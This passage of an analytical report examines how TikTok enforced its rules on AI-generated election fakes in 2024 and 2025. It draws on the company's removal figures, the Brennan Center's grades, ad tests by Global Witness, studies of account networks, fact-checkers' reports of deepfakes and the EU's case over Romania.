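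TikTok's quarterly global enforcement reports give some information about speed. Between April and June 2024, TikTok removed 178.8 million videos, 98.2% of them proactively and 93.5% within 24 hours, according to TechWorld BD. But those figures combine every policy, from nudity to scams, and software can recognise many of those violations far more easily than a false statement by a politician. The 6.5% that stayed up longer amounts to more than 11 million videos. A fake posted the night before a vote can also do most of its damage within 24 hours.

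Some removals were mistakes. TikTok reinstated about 5.4 million videos that quarter, or 3% of the number it removed. It is unclear whether the error rate was higher for AI videos, where moderators have to separate deception from satire.

TikTok sometimes published a percentage without the underlying count. For example, it told GMA News Online (2025) that it had proactively removed 98% of the misinformation it took down in the last quarter of 2024. TikTok can produce such counts for AI content. ITWeb reported that in a later quarter it removed 13,369 videos in South Africa under its AI-generated content policy.

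Outsiders also have few ways to check the figures. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers, reviewed the reports that large platforms filed under the EU code for the first half of 2024. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* found TikTok more structured than some rivals in certain areas, but found that no platform offered full transparency or independent verification. EDMO's review covered media literacy, research access and fact-checking, but not the commitments on AI.

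### The fall in early 2025

In the first half of 2025, TikTok's removals of AI videos in the EEA fell 53% to fewer than 25,000, and views of the removed videos fell 47%. Greer presented the fall as progress under the heading "clearer labels, fewer takedowns", pointing to a rise in labelled AI videos. A few months earlier, TikTok had presented the increase in removals as a success for its detection systems.

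Better labelling probably explains part of the drop, since a realistic AI video breaks the disclosure rule only if it is unlabelled. But the 2024 rules banned a fake of a politician taking bribes even if it was labelled. If labelling was the main reason for the drop, many of the earlier removals must have been for missing labels, and the 51,618 removals would include even fewer harmful election fakes than they seem to.

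The end of the 2024 election year is a weaker explanation. Croatia, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Romania all voted in the first half of 2025, and Greer wrote that the number of elections had increased. TikTok said it hadn't changed how it compiled the figures. The new detection models may have cleared a backlog of old videos in late 2024, leaving fewer to find. Moderators may have recorded more AI fakes under other policies, or AI videos may have become realistic enough that more escaped detection.

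Removals fell faster than views, so the average removed video had roughly 8,800 views, about 13% more than the 7,800 or so in the previous half-year. This rise is a small reason to doubt that TikTok was catching fakes earlier, and it contrasts with the decline that TikTok had called an effective control strategy. But the average has the same flaws as before, and a few viral videos could account for the change.

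## What outside tests and assessments found

TikTok's own figures can't include the fakes it missed, so evidence of those has to come from outside the company. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, graded TikTok on all eight of the accord's commitments. Other groups tested its advertising review, traced networks of accounts, or reported misleading videos to see how TikTok responded. Few of these tests involved AI fakes of politicians.

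### The Brennan Center's grades

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) drew on three rounds of statements by the companies: their letters to Senator Warner, their September 2024 updates on the accord's website, and their answers to a December request from the center. TikTok was one of six signatories that responded in every round. Each company's final grade on a commitment was its highest from the three rounds.

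| Commitment | Letter to Warner | September update | Reply to December request | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Assess own AI models | Partially met | Not met | Not met | Partially met |
| 3. Detect fakes | Met | Partially met | Met | Met |
| 4. Address fakes | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 5. Share with other companies | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
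| 6. Inform the public | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 7. Engage outside experts | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |
| 8. Support public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Met |

These grades are based on what TikTok said it did. In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the graders accepted the companies' claims as truthful and used no outside information to check them. A company "met" a commitment if it claimed to have done most of the things the accord gives as examples. The graders were more lenient where the accord says "might include", as it does for detection. TikTok could therefore earn the top grade for detection by describing its tools, whether or not they caught any fakes. A "not met" could simply mean that TikTok hadn't mentioned the subject.

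In its reply to the December request, TikTok cited a proactive removal rate of over 97% for the third quarter of 2024 as evidence of its detection. That rate covered all its integrity and authenticity rules, not just those on AI. TikTok also said it reported its removals of AI-generated content in its US Election Integrity Hub, but the Brennan Center recorded no figure from the hub.

The grade for cooperation between companies looks too generous, and "partially met" would have been fairer. The grade rests entirely on the letter to Warner, since TikTok didn't address the subject in the other two rounds. The graders listed TikTok's membership of two industry groups, its case study on AI labels for Partnership on AI, and its work with StopNCII. The case study does count as sharing good practice, but StopNCII deals with intimate images, and TikTok didn't tell Warner whether it would join a common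 database. Amazon got only "partially met" because it hadn't described anything beyond membership or participation. TikTok had done slightly more than that, but it named no tool or signal that it shared with other companies to catch election fakes.

Even TikTok's "partially met" grade for assessing its own models is doubtful. The graders relied on TikTok's statement that it was developing and testing models to help detect AI content. But the commitment covers the risk that a company's own AI tools could produce election fakes, and testing a detector doesn't address that risk.

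The Brennan Center acknowledged that outsiders often couldn't verify the companies' progress, and recommended that signatories of any future accord pay for independent audits.

### Advertisements with election falsehoods

Global Witness, a campaigning non-profit, tested TikTok's ad review in September 2024 by submitting eight ads that broke its rules. Ortutay (2024) reported the results in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation* on 17 October, less than three weeks before the American election. Some ads claimed that Americans could vote online or had to pass an English test to vote. Others encouraged violence or threatened election workers. According to Oremus (2024), another said that Donald Trump's convictions made him ineligible to run. All the ads were text-based, with numbers and symbols replacing some letters to make them harder for software to read.

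TikTok approved four of Global Witness's eight test ads, while Facebook approved one. YouTube also approved four, but wouldn't publish any without more identification from the testers. TikTok's spokesman, Ben Rathe, said the mistakes happened in "the first stage of moderation" and the ads never ran. They never ran because Global Witness withdrew them, so the test doesn't show whether a later check would have stopped them.

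TikTok's results in other tests that year were mixed. Before the European elections in June, it accepted false ads from Global Witness (Briefly, *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows*). TikTok acknowledged a policy violation and blamed human error (Digital Watch, *TikTok fails disinformation test ahead of EU elections, study reveals*). But it rejected all the prohibited ads in a test before the British election, a result Global Witness (2024) called encouraging.

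Eight ads are too few to estimate an error rate. But the American test shows that ads could pass TikTok's first review even when they broke both its ban on political advertising and its ban on election misinformation. Ortutay doesn't mention any AI-generated content in the ads, and the accord doesn't cover AI-written text.

### Foreign-run accounts and the American election

The Wall Street Journal's *Foreign TikTok Networks Are Pushing Political Lies to Americans* (2024) examined ordinary videos instead of ads. Its reporters set up a dozen automated accounts in the United States and programmed them to linger on political hashtags or mainstream news. The accounts watched more than 60,000 videos in the For You feed. The reporters noticed videos in which AI voices read false stories about Trump using the same odd phrases, and traced these videos to 91 accounts.

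Those accounts posted more than 3,000 videos in a month, and TikTok recommended their videos to nearly all of the Journal's test accounts. One video falsely claimed that Melania Trump had filed for divorce, according to the Washington Free Beacon (2024), a conservative news site. The Free Beacon also reported the Journal's estimate that TikTok had recommended videos from the 91 accounts more than 108 million times. That fits the Journal's calculation that the accounts could have earned about $10,000 at 10 cents per thousand views, which implies roughly 100 million views.

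TikTok investigated and confirmed that the accounts belonged to operations from China, Vietnam, Nigeria and Iran. It said it had removed almost half of them before the Journal contacted it, and it later removed more. The Journal's test accounts kept receiving nearly identical videos from other accounts. TikTok said that many of the accounts were linked to Vietnam and run to make money. They belonged to a network of about 650 accounts, some of which were exploiting TikTok's programme for paying creators. TikTok hadn't determined whether the Chinese accounts were part of a state-backed operation.

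AI made these videos cheap to produce, but the Journal described AI narrators, not faked recordings of Trump. A synthetic voice reading false claims about a candidate doesn't imitate the candidate, so most of the videos probably fell outside the accord. They are stronger evidence about how TikTok handled spam and recommended videos. TikTok's 2024 rules allowed it to keep such videos out of the For You feed, but the Journal found them there.

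Graphika, a research firm, found a Chinese operation that posed as American voters and sometimes used AI tools. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it had 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok. Only one video, on TikTok, gained much of an audience.

### Pro-Russian videos in West Africa

In August 2024 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online disinformation, published *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin*, a case study of 12 French-language accounts. The accounts praised Vladimir Putin and the military leaders of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and attacked French president Emmanuel Macron. At least eight appeared to use AI-generated scripts and narration. Much of the footage was real and came from news broadcasters, including Russia's RT, which TikTok had banned in 2022. One of the most popular videos, about Macron, had 150,000 plays.

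These accounts sometimes disclosed their use of AI. FasoMediaTV, which had over 100,000 followers, put the creator label on at least 140 videos but left it off many similar ones. It uploaded one video three times, twice with the label and once without. The unlabelled copy was cropped or resized, and DFRLab suggested that this might have been an attempt to avoid detection, but the uploader may have forgotten to switch on the label.

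DFRLab chose the 12 accounts as examples because TikTok's limited search made a broader study difficult. It reported no reply from TikTok. It did not link the videos to an election, so they are weak evidence about the accord, but they do show that creators labeled political content unevenly. AI use in the region later went well beyond narration. The BBC's *Deepfakes, celebrities, and fake news used to glorify the junta leader* (2025) described hundreds of AI-generated videos promoting Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, on TikTok and other platforms. One showed a fake Beyoncé in combat gear beside him.

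### What happened when fact-checkers reported videos

Fact-checkers from the German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory (GADMO), a branch of EDMO, tested how TikTok responded to reports of fakes. Around the European elections in June 2024, and again around the state elections in Saxony and Thuringia on 1 September, they searched Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for misleading posts and reported some of them. *Angstmache & Feindbilder* (Wegner, 2024) compared the results with what the platforms had promised under the EU disinformation code.

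Around the state elections, GADMO found three versions of a deepfake showing Ricarda Lang, then co-leader of the German Greens, with her lip trembling as if she were trying not to cry. One account posted a version on 21 August and asked in the caption whether she would soon be unemployed. Two others followed on 2 September, the day after the Greens did badly in the vote. None had an AI label. GADMO reported all three to TikTok and got no reply. All three were still online on 27 October, 67 days after the first appeared.

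The videos should have had labels, because TikTok required them on realistic AI content. It is less certain that TikTok also had to remove them. It banned misleading fakes that degraded a public figure but made exceptions for satire, and the captions present the clip as a joke. Two of the three videos were posted too late to affect the vote, and Wegner gives no view counts.

Even so, the Lang videos are a more direct test of enforcement than the Brennan Center's grades, because TikTok could hardly claim not to know about videos that fact-checkers had reported. One version carried a link to TikTok's election information page. Wegner took this as a sign that TikTok had reviewed the video, but it is weak evidence, since the caption had election hashtags and TikTok told Warner that it added prompts like this to election content.

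AI fakes were rare in GADMO's samples. GADMO collected 101 posts around the European elections and noticed only isolated deepfakes, which were about the war in Ukraine. Among 121 posts around the state elections, it counted three deepfakes, and only the Lang video was on TikTok. Wegner cautioned that the samples weren't representative.

TikTok's response to misleading posts made without AI was no better. In June GADMO reported seven Facebook posts and eight TikTok posts, and neither company replied about any of them. Twelve of the 15 were still online in late September. A TikTok video about a fake supermarket leaflet stayed up until 2 July, 25 days after GADMO reported it. Three of the eight TikTok posts shouldn't count against the company, though. They were campaign videos by the Greens. Wegner considered them political advertising, but TikTok banned only paid promotion.

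After a knife attack in Solingen in August, users of all three platforms shared a misleadingly shortened clip of a police chief. Facebook and Instagram attached a fact-check to it. Two copies on TikTok had no such notice and were still up in late October, although GADMO had reported them. The clip was a cheapfake, so the accord didn't cover it. GADMO found no fact-checks on TikTok in either period, but Wegner suspected that TikTok tended to delete false posts instead of adding notices.

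A larger European sample supports the same conclusion. Fundación Maldita (2024), a Spanish fact-checking organisation, looked at 1,321 posts that fact-checkers had debunked before the European elections. TikTok had taken visible action on 40% of the posts on its platform, compared with 88% for Facebook, 70% for Instagram, 30% for X and 25% for YouTube. The sample covered all kinds of disinformation, and Fundación Maldita gave no separate rate for AI fakes.

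Unlike TikTok's proactive removal rate, the 40% figure is based on posts that fact-checkers knew to be false, so it comes closer to measuring what TikTok misses. It may still make TikTok look worse than it was, because fact-checkers were unlikely to see videos that TikTok removed within minutes, and outsiders can't see when TikTok keeps a video out of the For You feed.

EDMO's Europe-wide review of the first half of 2024 rated the platforms' reports and surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries, but didn't test individual fakes. The experts considered the platforms' efforts very limited overall. EDMO also found that TikTok listed its fact-checking partnerships without giving enough evidence that they worked.

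### Romania

Romania had the most serious election dispute involving TikTok in 2024, but AI fakes were a small part of it. The Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election after Călin Georgescu won the first round. Romanian authorities had reported massive disinformation campaigns and bots on TikTok, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). In December 2024, the European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to manage risks such as election interference.

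The Romanian case is mainly about coordinated accounts and TikTok's recommendations. Labels on AI videos would not have stopped the large network that posted comments supporting Georgescu. TikTok mentioned AI in its description of only one Romanian network, which promoted a rival party.

The case was still open in October 2026, when DailyBusiness.ro reported that the Commission was seeking evidence and further information from TikTok. The Commission could fine the company up to 6% of its global turnover.

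On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the same law. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) reports that this was the Commission's first such finding about a social media platform's recommendation system. The finding concerns "rabbit holes", in which TikTok keeps recommending similar harmful videos to the same person, and not whether a network of fake accounts manipulated the recommendations in Romania.
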